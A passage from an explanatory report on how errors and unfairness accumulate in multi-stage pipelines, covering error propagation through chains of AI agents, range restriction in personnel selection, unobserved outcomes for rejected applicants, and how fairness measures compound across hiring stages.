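Factual accuracy, measured separately, fell slightly over the same chains, from 0.789 to 0.769. Later agents deleted 11% of claims and spoiled or needlessly removed another 4% that had been correct. Agent orderings that ended with GPT-5.3 left more unsupported content but scored higher on accuracy, at about 0.79. Whether errors shrink along a chain depends partly on whether omissions count as errors. If the agents left Marta's nine years of experience out of her summary, it would contain one fewer claim that could be false, but she might still lose the job because of the omission.

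Jamshidi and colleagues describe the score with an equation in which each new value is a fixed fraction of the last plus a constant. The equation has the same form as the introduce-and-repair model and implies that each drop should be smaller than the one before. In the three-agent chains, the score went from 0.42 to 0.35 to 0.27, so the second drop was slightly larger. Constant rates were unlikely because each step used a different model. The study gives results only for two and three agents, too few to show whether the score levels off.

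### Chains with almost no repair

Some errors hardly ever disappear. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted one false claim in a team of agents and recorded which agents came to rely on it. They modelled the chance that an agent takes up the claim from one other agent in a given round, and the chance that it drops the claim again. In a layered chain, the best-fitting values were 92% for taking it up and 0.5% for dropping it, and the claim ended up in 92% of the agents' work.

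In a team where all the agents read each other's messages, an agent had only a 37% chance of taking up the claim from any one colleague, yet the claim reached 98% of the agents' work because each agent had several colleagues to take it from. If three of them already rely on the claim, the agent's chance of taking it up in a round is 1 − 0.63³, or 75%. The introduce-and-repair model leaves out this effect, because its introduction rate stays the same no matter how many other agents are already wrong.

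Barrak's agents repaired about a quarter of the errors they received, while Xie and colleagues' agents repaired almost none. The tasks may explain the difference. An agent can check an answer to an exam question by working it out again, but if another agent passes on the claim that a project requires a certain version of a software library, it may have nothing to check that against.

### Predicting the system from its agents

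If repair varies this much, an engineer would do better to measure each agent than to assume they all repair errors at the same rate. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, propose a method called REPA for doing this. They run the same question through a system twice, once with a planted error, and have a separate language model score how much each agent's input and output changed between runs.

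REPA uses many such pairs to estimate two things for each agent: how errors from the source and from earlier agents change what it reads, and how a change in what it reads alters what it writes. Both estimates are matrices because the method tracks four kinds of error (false facts, hallucinations, departures from the source and irrelevance), and one kind can lead to another. To predict the effect on the final output, REPA multiplies the estimates along each path through the system and adds the products.

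With only one kind of error, each matrix becomes a single number. Suppose agent 1 passes on 60% of a change in its input, agent 2 passes on 50% and agent 3 passes on 80%. In a simple chain, 24% of the original change reaches the end (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8). If agent 3 also reads agent 1's output directly, and the two changes add, the second path contributes another 48% (0.6 × 0.8), for a total of 72%. An extra connection can therefore undo the error reduction from an agent in the middle of the chain.

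Yu and colleagues tested REPA on questions that required facts from several documents. They used Qwen2.5-14B and two Qwen3.5 models, with 9 and 122 billion parameters, in six kinds of system, including chains, votes and debates. REPA's predictions of which conditions would be most sensitive to errors had a mean rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured results, where 1 is a perfect ordering. A regression directly from the planted error to the final output, without the steps in between, had a correlation of 0.47.

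The method ranks systems much better than it predicts the size of an effect. Its average error in predicting the size was 0.22 to 0.24, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for the regression. It predicts how much the final text changes, not the probability of a wrong answer. In a further test on ten subject areas, the rank correlation averaged 0.81 but ranged from 0.50 to 0.93.

Even so, the measurements may help engineers decide what to repair. Yu and colleagues disabled the instructions of selected agents, then let a repair policy restore only one agent's instructions. Accuracy was about 0.17 with the instructions disabled, 0.31 after restoring those REPA selected, and 0.32 in the intact system. REPA also did better than picking the agent whose output had changed the most, since that agent may only be passing on a fault from an earlier agent.

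### Error amplification by team structure

Researchers can also compare whole teams with a single agent. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a study led by Google researchers, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. The nine models were three sizes of GPT-5; Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro; and Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5.

In an independent team, the agents work alone and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them. In a centralised team, an agent called the orchestrator hands out the work and checks the results. Agents in a decentralised team debate each other, and a hybrid team combines an orchestrator with some direct exchange between the other agents.

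The study is best known for its error amplification factors, which run from 4.4 for centralised teams to 17.2 for independent ones. These are estimates of how much extra work coordination failures cause, which the researchers derived from the text that the agents produced along the way. The 17.2 cannot mean that an independent team fails 17 times as many tasks as a single agent, because the single agents already failed 53% of them. The differences in success rates are much less dramatic.

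| Structure | Amplification factor | Tasks completed | Failures relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |

The last column is calculated from the overall success rates. Kim, Gu and colleagues put the ratio of failures at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. In their statistical model, the amplification factor did not significantly predict performance once they accounted for other features of the teams.

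Checking between agents still seems to matter. Factual errors fell by 23% on average in teams where agents checked each other's work or an orchestrator checked it, and rose by about 5% in teams whose agents worked independently. But the task mattered more than the team's structure. On financial analysis, which agents can divide into separate pieces of research, centralised teams completed 63% of the tasks and single agents 35%. In a game that requires crafting objects in a strict sequence of steps, single agents completed 57% and independent teams 17%. All the teams had the same total computing budget as the single agent, and on the crafting tasks they used much of it on messages about steps that one agent could have carried out itself.

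No one seems to have published an independent replication of the amplification factors. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) repeats the 17.2 and 4.4 figures next to a theorem that does not fit them if they are failure ratios. Under the theorem, n independent agents with the same chance of failure can fail at most n times as often as one agent. The independent teams had three agents, so their ratio could not exceed 3.

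Kim, Gu and colleagues tested three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, on the web-search tasks, one of the six sets. They compared success rates but did not measure the amplification factors again. With GPT-5.2, independent teams did worse than a single agent (35% against 45%), but with both Gemini models they did slightly better, so the disadvantage of independent teams may not hold for every model.

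The newest models used as agents in these studies are GPT-5.3 and Qwen3.5, which later generations have since replaced. Stronger models do not necessarily correct more errors. The position paper *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that large models agreed with each other almost completely and corrected very few errors, while small ones remained more independent. It suggests that a capable model's fluent reasoning makes its mistakes more persuasive to the next agent.

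### Why one multiplication rule does not fit

Multiplying agents' success rates, as in 0.95¹⁰ for ten agents, gives a pipeline's accuracy only if no agent repairs earlier errors and the agents fail independently. The result can be far off when agents do repair errors. In Barrak's AGIEval results, the planners were wrong 18% of the time. If the executor and critic had each made correct answers wrong at that rate and repaired nothing, 45% of the final answers would have been wrong, but only 11% were.

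If a faulty document misleads all ten agents on the same 5% of cases, and they make no other mistakes, 5% of the final work is faulty, rather than the 40% expected if their errors were independent. Filters that share their mistakes lose fewer qualified applicants for the same reason. But later agents may not correct these errors at the usual rate, because they have all read the same document.

Yu and colleagues found that accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average when they gave one agent a false statement, and by 16 to 27 points when they put the statement into the input that all the agents shared. Some of the difference arises because the shared statement appears in more places, but sharing it also leaves no agent with a clean version that could contradict it. The largest Qwen model was the most accurate before the researchers planted the error, yet it lost 21 to 33 points.

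A measured repair rate can also be misleading when some errors come from a shared source that no agent can correct. Suppose an agent repairs 20 of 100 faulty summaries. If all the faults are equally easy to repair, and no agent adds new ones, about 11 faulty summaries remain after ten such agents. But suppose half the faults come from the shared source, and each agent repairs 40% of the others. The first agent still repairs 20, but about 50 faulty summaries remain after ten agents because the repair rate falls as the repairable faults run out. Barrak's critics repaired as large a share of errors as the executors before them, so the repair rate did not fall over those two rounds, but two rounds are too few to rule out a decline.

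In the hiring chain, the program that extracts text from Marta's CV might misread the dates before any agent sees them. Nine further agents could then check the summary against the extracted text and find nothing wrong.

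## Why is a stage hard to judge from the cases that reach it?

A company that wants to know how well its test works will usually study the people who took it. In the hiring pipeline, those are the 400 of the 1,000 applicants who passed the CV screen. The company can compare test scores with job performance only for the ten people it hired.

Results from such a group can differ a lot from results for all applicants. In the earlier example of two screening models whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second model passes 156 of the 240 unqualified people who reach it, or 65%, compared with 30% in a stand-alone test. Both figures are correct. They differ because the first model has already rejected most of the unqualified people the second would have caught.

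### Range restriction

Personnel psychologists usually measure a test's validity as the correlation between people's scores and their later job performance. That correlation depends partly on how much the scores vary. If a company hires only high scorers, the scores of those hired vary less, which psychologists call range restriction. Other things, such as motivation or a good manager, then explain more of the differences in how they perform.

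The restriction is direct when the company selected people on the same test it is now evaluating. Let r be the correlation among everyone who took the test, and u the standard deviation of scores among those who passed, divided by the standard deviation among everyone. The correlation among those who passed is

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

The formula follows from assuming that performance rises with test scores along a straight line and that people scatter equally widely around that line at every score. Selection on the test then changes neither the line nor the scatter. If both measures start with a standard deviation of 1, the part of performance the test predicts has a standard deviation of r before selection and ru after it. The part the test does not predict keeps its variance of 1 − r². Dividing ru by the standard deviation of performance after selection gives r′.

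The company's test passes the top quarter of those who take it. If the scores follow a normal distribution, this roughly halves their standard deviation, so u is 0.5. A test with a true correlation of 0.50 with performance then has a correlation of 0.25/√0.8125, or 0.28, among those who passed. The same test therefore seems to explain 8% of the variation in performance instead of 25%.

### Restriction from an earlier stage

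At a later stage, some of the restriction is usually indirect, because an earlier stage selected people on something else. Mendoza and colleagues describe, for example, how the US Transportation Security Administration hired airport screeners in stages. After an online application, 48% of candidates passed a computerised test, and 86% of those then passed an interview, a physical test and a medical evaluation. A study of the interview would therefore leave out more than half of the people who took the computerised test.

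How much this matters depends on how closely the earlier and later measures are related. In the table below, a CV screen passes the top 40% of applicants, and the CV and test scores each have a true correlation of 0.50 with performance. The figures assume normal distributions.

| Correlation between CV score and test score | Spread of test scores after the screen (1 = all applicants) | Test's correlation with performance after the screen |
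|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.97 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.31 |

The correlation can fall considerably even when the spread of scores changes little. In the second row, the spread falls by 9% and the correlation by about 20%, because the screen also removes some of the variation that test scores and performance share.

Mendoza and colleagues treat this as a missing-data problem. When applicants must pass two tests in turn, everyone has a score on the first test, those who passed it have a score on the second, and only those who passed both have a performance rating. Mendoza and colleagues drew 300 simulated applicants from a population in which the two tests and performance all correlate at 0.50. They kept the top 200 on the first test, then the top 100 of those on the second. Among the final 100, each test explained only 6–7% of the variation in performance,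 compared with 25% in the population.

Every correlation calculated from those 100 people is biased. But a regression that predicts performance from both tests has the right slopes, because it includes everything that determined who was selected. An analyst can use it to fill in plausible ratings for the people who have none. Multiple imputation does this many times with random variation and averages the results. The two tests explained an estimated 17% and 21% of the variation in performance with 20 filled-in datasets, but only 9% and 12% with ten, so a correction that rests on 100 ratings can be quite unstable.

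The method assumes that the recorded scores account for who is missing. This assumption fails if a recruiter sometimes acts on an unrecorded impression, or if strong candidates never apply. We cannot tell from the recorded data whether it holds. Mendoza and colleagues think it will hold in most selection systems, and they cite evidence that mild violations do little damage. Their view seems more plausible for a fixed cut-off than for a recruiter reading summaries.

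### Gaps between groups

Earlier selection also distorts comparisons between groups. Suppose two groups differ by 1 standard deviation on the CV screen and by 0.7 on the test, and the two scores correlate at 0.5 within each group. A cut-off that passes half of the higher-scoring group passes only 16% of the other. That 16% is further above its own group's average on the screen than the higher-scoring group's passers are above theirs, so it also tends to be further above average on the test. Among those who pass, the test gap is about 0.37 instead of 0.7.

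In simulations of two-hurdle selection, the measured gap between groups on the second test was 30–70% too small when few people passed the first screen, the groups' scores on that screen differed widely, and scores on the two hurdles correlated above 0.30. A company comparing its stages with such data might conclude that the second test treats the groups more equally than it does.

Something like this may have happened with work sample tests, in which applicants carry out tasks from the job. The usual estimate of the gap between Black and White Americans on these tests was 0.38 standard deviations. *Work Sample Tests in Personnel Selection* (Roth, Bobko and colleagues, 2008) found a gap of 0.73 among job applicants. Range restriction was only one problem with the older figure, which also included tests that were not work samples.

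Using the same cut-off for two groups can also make a test look less valid for one of them. *Differential Validity for Cognitive Ability Tests in Employment and Educational Settings*, by Roth, Le and colleagues, gives an example from earlier work in which the test has a true correlation of 0.50 with performance in both groups, but the groups' average scores differ by 1 standard deviation. If 40% of White applicants pass, the correlation among those who pass is 0.31 for White applicants and 0.23 for Black applicants, because the cut-off removes more of the Black applicants' range of scores.

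Their data from more than 3,000 real applicants for administrative posts show the same narrowing. A cut-off that passed 80% of all applicants left White applicants with 75% of their original spread of scores and Black applicants with 64%. In their simulations, this unequal narrowing could explain the lower validity that earlier studies had observed for Black employees and students, but not the much larger difference in validity in military data. Unequal narrowing can also exaggerate a real difference in validity between groups.

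### The dispute over correction

An analyst who knows u can reverse the formula to recover the correlation among all applicants, but the result depends heavily on u. An observed correlation of 0.28 becomes 0.50 if u is 0.5, but only 0.31 if u is 0.9. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) argues that researchers had for decades assumed too much restriction and therefore overestimated how well selection methods work.

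Sackett and colleagues trace the error to how researchers pooled many studies. Few studies reported the spread of applicants' scores, so researchers calculated an average correction from those few and applied it to every study. The studies that reported the spread had tested applicants, often to select them. But about 80% of all the studies had tested existing employees, whom the employer had hired on some other basis. In those studies, hiring restricted the spread of test scores only indirectly. Sackett and colleagues calculate that at least 90% of the spread remains in such cases, unless the test correlates above 0.5 with the measure used for hiring or the employer hired a tenth of applicants or fewer.

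One European analysis of cognitive ability tests covered 120 studies, 78% of them on existing employees. Its estimate of range restriction came from 20 studies. Correcting for that restriction and for unreliable performance ratings raised the average correlation with job performance from 0.29 to 0.62.

Sackett and colleagues made no correction where they lacked the information for a sound one, on the principle that a small underestimate is better than a large overestimate. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists their revised figures. The validity of cognitive ability tests fell from 0.51 to 0.31, and that of work samples from 0.54 to 0.33. Structured interviews fell less, from 0.51 to 0.42, and moved to the top of the ranking. Some of the changes come from newer data rather than from the corrections.

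Critics replied that missing information about restriction does not mean that no restriction occurred. In *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023) point out that employers often combine several measures. If two measures are weighted equally and are not negatively correlated, their combination correlates with each of them at 0.71 or more. Oh, Mendoza and Le would estimate the applicants' spread from national test data, adjusted downwards, rather than assume no restriction.

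Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, also object to the Case IV correction method, which assumes that the earlier selection is related to performance only through what the later test measures. If that assumption held in the second row of the table above, the test's correlation would fall from 0.50 to 0.47 rather than to 0.40. But an earlier stage is normally included because it measures something useful that the later one does not.

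In *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis*, Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023) answered that they favour correction whenever the necessary information exists, and that the heavily restricted cases their critics describe are uncommon. In *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"*, they cite a 1984 analysis in which the observed validity of cognitive tests was 0.34 in studies of existing employees, 0.30 when employers tested applicants but did not use the scores, and 0.26 when they did. The order fits their argument that using a test to select people restricts its scores more, but it doesn't show how much restriction the 0.34 figure already contained.

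In *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025) object that the revised ranking compares corrected figures for some methods with uncorrected figures for others, so a difference between two methods may reflect only the correction. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2025) reply in *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation* that most of these criticisms are unrelated to the principle of avoiding unsupported corrections. In *Range Restriction Corrections in Personnel Selection*, Le, Oh and colleagues (2025) propose a method that uses Case IV only to estimate one missing quantity, the narrowing of performance ratings, and then applies a less restrictive correction.

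Both sides accept the basic formulas but disagree about how much restriction there was in old studies whose authors did not record it. A company that keeps the scores of everyone who took each assessment, including the people it rejected, can measure the restriction directly.

Both sides also agree that indirect restriction is severe when the earlier and later measures are closely related, which could easily happen when two similar AI models score the same applicants. At a correlation of 0.9, the table's test keeps only two-thirds of its spread. Sackett and colleagues expect such cases to become more common as employers try out new technology to measure the same abilities. The usual corrections do not directly apply to a series of hurdles, according to Oh, Mendoza and Le, who name the 2004 method of Mendoza and colleagues as an exception.

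### Outcomes that nobody observes

Machine learning researchers call a closely related problem selective labels. The label is the outcome a model should predict, such as whether a borrower repays a loan, and it exists only for the selected cases. *Learning Fair Policies for Multi-stage Selection Problems from Observational Data* (Jia, Hanasusanto and colleagues, 2023) describes a version with several stages, in which each stage reveals new information about the candidates who reach it and the final outcome is known only for those who pass every stage.

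If the CV screen had rejected Marta, the company would have had no test score, summary or performance review for her, so its later records could not have shown that the rejection was a mistake.

Looking only at the cases that reach a later stage makes that stage look responsible for more than its share of the errors. Suppose 200 of 1,000 applicants are suitable, an initial screen rejects 100 of them, and a later test rejects another 20. An auditor who investigates everyone who failed the test will find 20 wrongful rejections. The screen made five times as many, but the auditor would have to investigate the applicants it rejected to find them.

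Bad hires have the opposite problem, because the company does observe them, and the recruiter made the final decision on every one. Suppose the recruiter's judgement multiplies the odds that a chosen candidate is suitable by 3. If 80% of the candidates who reach the recruiter are suitable, about 92% of the hires will be. If a worse screen lowers that 80% to 50%, only 75% of the hires will be suitable, so the recruiter's record will be worse even though their judgement is as good as before.

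This bias against later stages comes mainly from the missing outcomes and from the harder mix of cases that reach those stages. Range restriction does not necessarily add to the bias. In Mendoza and colleagues' example, it made both tests look equally weak.

The company can make matters worse by training a new screening model on the people it hired. Jia and colleagues warn that such a model learns from a narrow set of people and is then used to screen a much more varied one. It may treat groups unequally in use even if it passed a fairness test on the training data.

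### Finding out about rejected cases

The most direct remedy is to let a random sample of rejected cases through. In the example, the screen rejected 600 people, of whom 100 were suitable. The company could pick 30 of the 600 at random and send them on to the test with everyone else, without telling the staff at later stages who they are. About five should turn out to be suitable. But with a sample this small, finding five is consistent with anywhere from about 35 to 210 wrongful rejections among the 600. A sample of 200 would narrow this range to roughly 70 to 135, but would require 50% more tests than the company runs now.

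Testing the sampled people is also cheaper than hiring them, but the company has to hire them to learn how they perform in the job, and five out of six would be unsuitable. It could stop at the test or an interview and treat a good result as a sign of suitability, but then any fault in that assessment affects its estimate of the screen's errors. In lending, approving sampled applicants leads to unpaid loans, and in bail decisions, releasing sampled defendants may lead to crimes against other people. A decision-maker can limit the harm by sampling risky cases less often, as long as it gives every case some chance of selection and records that chance.

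Another option is to follow rejected cases elsewhere. A company could ask rejected applicants a year later whether they found similar work and how it went, and a lender could check whether someone it refused repaid another lender. This avoids putting unsuitable people in the job, but it requires consent and access to data, and the other job or loan may differ. The people with a record elsewhere are also a selected group, because another employer or lender had to accept them. If employers use similar screening models, the applicants they all wrongly reject will have no record anywhere. Some outcomes can't be observed at all, such as whether a defendant held in jail would have committed a crime if released.

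Differences between decision-makers sometimes provide the missing cases. Jia and colleagues mention an approach by Lakkaraju and co-authors that relies on some people being more lenient than others. If two recruiters receive similar candidates, the candidates only the lenient recruiter accepts give some idea of whom the strict one wrongly rejects. This comparison isn't possible with a single model that uses a single threshold.

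Jia and colleagues correct the existing data statistically with inverse probability weighting, which makes each observed case also count for similar cases that dropped out. Suppose applicants with a career break have a 20% chance of passing the screen and then a 25% chance of passing the test. Only one in 20 has an observed outcome, so each of these counts 20 times. Jia and colleagues use these weights to search for selection rules that raise the share of suitable people among those selected while limiting unfairness. On adapted public datasets, their rules could raise that share by 11.6% and reduce their measure of unfairness by 38%, compared with the existing selection policy.

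Like multiple imputation, the method assumes that each decision depends only on recorded information. It also assumes positivity, meaning that every kind of case has some chance of passing every stage. If the screen rejects everyone with a career break, there is nobody to weight, and the data contain no information about how such people would have performed.

A fixed cut-off violates the positivity assumption because nobody below it can pass. Range restriction formulas extend the straight line fitted to high scorers down to low scorers, which works only if the same line holds there. Random pass-through instead provides data on the low scorers. If the company randomly passes 5% of the applicants it would have rejected, every applicant has at least a 5% chance of passing, and each sampled person counts 20 times in the estimates. One unusual person also counts 20 times, so the estimates stay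 uncertain until the company has sampled many people.

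## Can fair stages make an unfair pipeline?

Every stage of a pipeline can pass a fairness check that the pipeline as a whole fails. The simplest reason is that small differences between groups multiply from one stage to the next. It can also happen because the stages define "qualified" differently, or because a later stage compares people with the others who passed the earlier stages.

### The adverse impact ratio

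The adverse impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. In an example from Raghavan and Kim (2024), an employer selects 67% of Black applicants and 90% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.74. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from US employment law, a ratio below 0.80 signals adverse impact, so this employer fails. Raghavan and Kim consider the rule a poor measure of whether an algorithm is fair.

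Suppose 10,000 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply to a company that filters applicants in three stages. At each stage, group B's pass rate is 85% of group A's.

| Stage | Group A left | Group B left | Ratio at this stage | Ratio so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 10,000 | 10,000 | | |
| CV screen | 4,000 | 3,400 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Test | 1,000 | 723 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Recruiter's decision | 100 | 61 | 0.85 | 0.61 |

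All three stages satisfy the four-fifths rule, but the company hires only 61 people from group B for every 100 from group A. The pipeline's ratio is the product of the stage ratios, as long as each stage ratio is calculated from the people who reached that stage and the comparison group stays the same. This holds even if the stages' errors are not independent. For the pipeline to reach 0.80, three stages with equal ratios would each need about 0.93. Seven stages, the number in the Barcelona employment agency's process, would each need about 0.97.

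A later stage can also offset an earlier one. If a group's selection ratio is 0.70 at the first stage and 1.20 at the second, the pipeline's ratio is 0.84, so the pipeline passes the four-fifths rule even though its first stage fails. But the people rejected at the first stage gain nothing from the second. The US Supreme Court considered in *Connecticut v. Teal* whether a good final result excuses such a stage.

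Bobko and Roth (2004), in *The Four-Fifths Rule for Assessing Adverse Impact*, find the rule simple to calculate but ambiguous in definition and use. It is also weak at stages that pass nearly everyone. A screen that passes 95% of one group and 80% of the other satisfies the rule with a ratio of 0.84, although it rejects people from the second group at four times the rate.

### Fairness to qualified people

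The adverse impact ratio compares all applicants, qualified or not. Bower and colleagues instead start from equal opportunity, which requires that qualified people in each group have the same chance of a favourable decision. They add a factor that lets a decision-maker correct for known bias. A stage has the factor 1 + ε if qualified minority applicants pass at least 1 + ε times as often as qualified majority applicants.

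Bower and colleagues prove that if an interview stage has the factor 1 + ε and a hiring stage has the factor 1 + δ, the whole pipeline has the factor (1 + ε)(1 + δ). Because nobody gets the job without an interview, a qualified person's chance of being hired is the chance of an interview times the chance of being hired after one. For the minority group, the first chance is at least 1 + ε times the majority's, and the second is at least 1 + δ times the majority's. Multiplying the two inequalities gives the result.

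In one example, a company interviews 20 of 100 applicants and hires two. Ninety applicants belong to the majority and ten to the minority, and the same share of each group is qualified. A stage can multiply the minority's chance of selection, relative to the majority's, by a factor of 3 or 1/3.

| Interview factor | Hiring factor | Majority interviewed | Minority interviewed | Majority hired | Minority hired |
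|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 15 | 5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 18 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 15 | 5 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| 1/3 | 3 | 19.3 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 0.2 |

A correction at either stage has the same expected effect on hiring, and an equal bias at the other stage cancels it. Bower and colleagues suggest that the public may accept a preference at the interview stage more readily than one at the hiring stage.

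But these figures are averages, and the order of the stages matters more in a single round of hiring. In the last row, the company interviews 0.7 minority applicants on average, so in more than a quarter of rounds it interviews none, and the hiring stage has no minority applicant to favour. Bower and colleagues therefore advise getting the first stage right, because a later stage cannot always correct its unfairness.

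The proof also requires the interview stage to be fair to people who are qualified for the job. This condition is demanding because a CV screen normally selects people who are qualified for an interview. Suppose each group contains 100 people who could do the job. In group A, 90 of them have a good CV, but in group B only 60 do, because fewer of them had advice on writing one. The screen passes everyone with a good CV and nobody else. The company then hires half of the qualified people it interviews from each group, which is 45 from group A and 30 from group B. Both stages are fair by their own definitions of "qualified", but a capable person in group B is only two-thirds as likely to be hired as a capable person in group A.

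The condition is easiest to meet when one organisation runs every stage and tests each against the same final goal. But a vendor that tests a CV screen against recruiters' past interview decisions has not tested whether the screen is fair to people who would do well in the job.

### Fair at every stage or only at the end

Emelianov, Arvanitakis and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Local Fairness in Multistage Selection*, distinguish local from global fairness. A pipeline is locally fair if, at every stage, the people who reach it pass at the same rate in each group. It is globally fair if the groups' final selection rates are equal, regardless of the pass rates at each stage. Both definitions also work for equal opportunity, by counting only people suitable for the final selection.

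Local fairness implies global fairness. If both groups pass the first stage at the same rate, and those who remain pass the second at the same rate, the groups' overall pass rates are equal too. This doesn't contradict the example with three ratios of 0.85, because local fairness requires a ratio of exactly 1 at each stage. With a tolerance such as the four-fifths rule, every stage can meet the standard while the pipeline as a whole fails it. Emelianov and colleagues also avoid the problem with the CV screen, because they judge suitability at every stage by the final goal.

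A globally fair pipeline need not be locally fair, and allowing unfair stages can be valuable. For example, a company might have two groups of 100 applicants, each with 20 suitable people. CVs identify the suitable people in group A perfectly but reveal nothing about who is suitable in group B. Interviews identify the suitable people in both groups. The company can interview 100 people and will hire 16 from each group.

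| Design | Interviewed from A | Interviewed from B | Suitable people hired | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Globally fair | 20 | 80 | 32 of 32 | 100% |
| Locally fair | 50 | 50 | 26 of 32 | 81% |

The globally fair design gives most of the interviews to group B, where they provide new information. With only 50 interviews, the company finds about ten suitable people in group B and has to fill the other six places with unsuitable ones. The drawback is a large difference at the first stage, where 20% of group A and 80% of group B get an interview. Cohen and colleagues use similar reasoning when they propose giving more tests to groups whose skills the tests measure less accurately.

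Emelianov and colleagues define the price of local fairness as the best precision of a globally fair selection divided by the best precision of a locally fair one. In the example, it is 100/81, or about 1.23. The price cannot exceed 1 divided by the share of suitable people among the applicants, because picking people at random is locally fair and has a precision equal to that share.

In the paper's experiments, the price, defined as the ratio of globally fair precision to locally fair precision, reached 1.6. The introduction describes this as a 60% reduction in precision, but the reduction is 37.5%, since 1/1.6 is 0.625. The 60% figure is how much higher the globally fair precision is. For example, if a globally fair selection had 80% precision, the locally fair one would have 50%.

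The experiments used public records on income, reoffending and credit, reduced to six yes-or-no features and split artificially into two stages, with 30% of people selected at the end. Local fairness generally reduced performance less, relative to global fairness, when the algorithm could see group membership from the first stage. If group membership appeared only at the second stage, a globally fair algorithm could still compensate there for an unequal first stage, whereas a locally fair one had to limit inequality from the start. Seeing group membership early also let the globally fair algorithm treat groups more differently along the way, with the gap in first-stage pass rates reaching about 60 percentage points in some cases.

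In most cases, either requiring fairness at every stage reduced the quality of the final selection only slightly, or the first-stage gap was small, so a decision-maker could often get close to both kinds of fairness. But Emelianov and colleagues assume that the decision-maker knows exactly how features relate to suitability in every group. A company that never learns how its rejected applicants would have performed lacks this knowledge, and could get the balance wrong in either direction.

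### Comparison with whoever else got through

Equal rates for groups do not guarantee that similar individuals receive similar treatment. Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020) study this second requirement, called individual fairness, in *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*. It uses a measure of how different two people are for a given task, and the difference between their chances of a good outcome must be no larger than that measured difference.

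They show that two stages can each meet this requirement while the pipeline violates it as badly as possible. Suppose 100 equally qualified people are divided in advance into ten teams of ten. The company hires one team at random, so everyone has a 10% chance of a job. A manager later treats everyone on the hired team equally, giving them all a bonus if they are the seventh team and no bonus otherwise. Equally qualified people therefore have either a 100% or a 0% chance of a bonus if hired, depending only on their team.

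In a less artificial version, there is no favourite team, and a manager judges people against their colleagues. Dwork and colleagues compare two teams of five under two bonus policies. One divides a fixed pool of 100 according to qualifications, and the other pays everyone on a team the same amount, based on the team's average. Four of the ten people show the effect.

| Person | Team | Qualification | Share of fixed pool | Equal team bonus |
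|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 0.8 | 35 | 60 |
| Bob | 1 | 0.7 | 25 | 60 |
| Frank | 2 | 0.8 | 57 | 40 |
| George | 2 | 0.6 | 36 | 40 |

Alice and Frank are equally qualified, but under the fixed pool Alice gets much less because she shares the top bonus with an equally strong colleague. George also gets more than Bob, who is better qualified. The equal bonus reverses the advantage because Alice's team has the higher average.

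One unlucky placement is not necessarily unfair, since Alice and Frank might have been equally likely to join either team. It becomes unfair when the hiring stage systematically gives some people stronger competition. Dwork and colleagues describe a company that hires talented minority members together so they can support each other. If the company later promotes the best person on each team, the talented minority members compete with one another, while each talented majority member is the strongest on their team. Separating the talented minority members solves this problem but lowers their pay if the company bases bonuses on team averages.

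Auditors who checked each stage separately would find nothing wrong. The hiring auditor would see that similar people had similar chances of selection, and the bonus auditor would see that each team's bonuses followed its members' qualifications. Neither would compare people on different teams. Checking that the teams have similar average quality doesn't help much, because a malicious company could put each minority member on a team with a slightly stronger majority member. Minority members would then rarely rank first, even on a team of average quality.

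An audit of the whole pipeline could detect the problem, but its result depends on whom it counts. In the example with ten teams, the gap in the chance of a bonus is 10 percentage points among all applicants and 100 points among those hired. Dwork and colleagues also object that judging the pipeline only as a whole gives little guidance on designing any one stage, and that a company would have to redo the assessment whenever it changed its bonus policy.

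They propose instead to make the first stage robust, meaning fair in combination with every later policy from an agreed family. The designers of the later stage can choose their policy afterwards, as long as they state in advance how much a person's treatment may depend on the rest of the group. The first stage must then give similar people similar chances of ending up in each kind of group.

How hard it is to keep the whole pipeline fair depends on the later stage. If that stage judges everyone against a fixed standard, any individually fair first stage will do. If the only guarantee is that replacing one person with a similar one will not change the treatment much, the first stage has to make teams that differ only in that swap about equally likely. One procedure gives each applicant a probability of passing based on qualifications and draws at random for each. If enough applicants pass,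 it picks the team from them at random, and otherwise it starts again. If the later stage looks only at the mix of quality levels in a team, the company can fix how many people it wants from each level, within limits, and choose fairly inside each level.

These mathematical results require all stages to share a measure of similarity. They also rule out some ordinary practices, such as a strict cut-off, which violates individual fairness by itself because it separates two people whose scores are almost the same. For some families of later policies, no robust first stage exists.

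In the company's pipeline, the recruiter's stage is the most exposed to this problem, because the recruiter picks ten people out of 100. If the recruiter compares all 100 summaries at once, every candidate faces the same competition. But if the summary agent delivers them in batches of ten and the recruiter hires the best of each batch, who gets a job could depend on how the agent sorts candidates into batches.

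### How large the gaps become in simulated hiring

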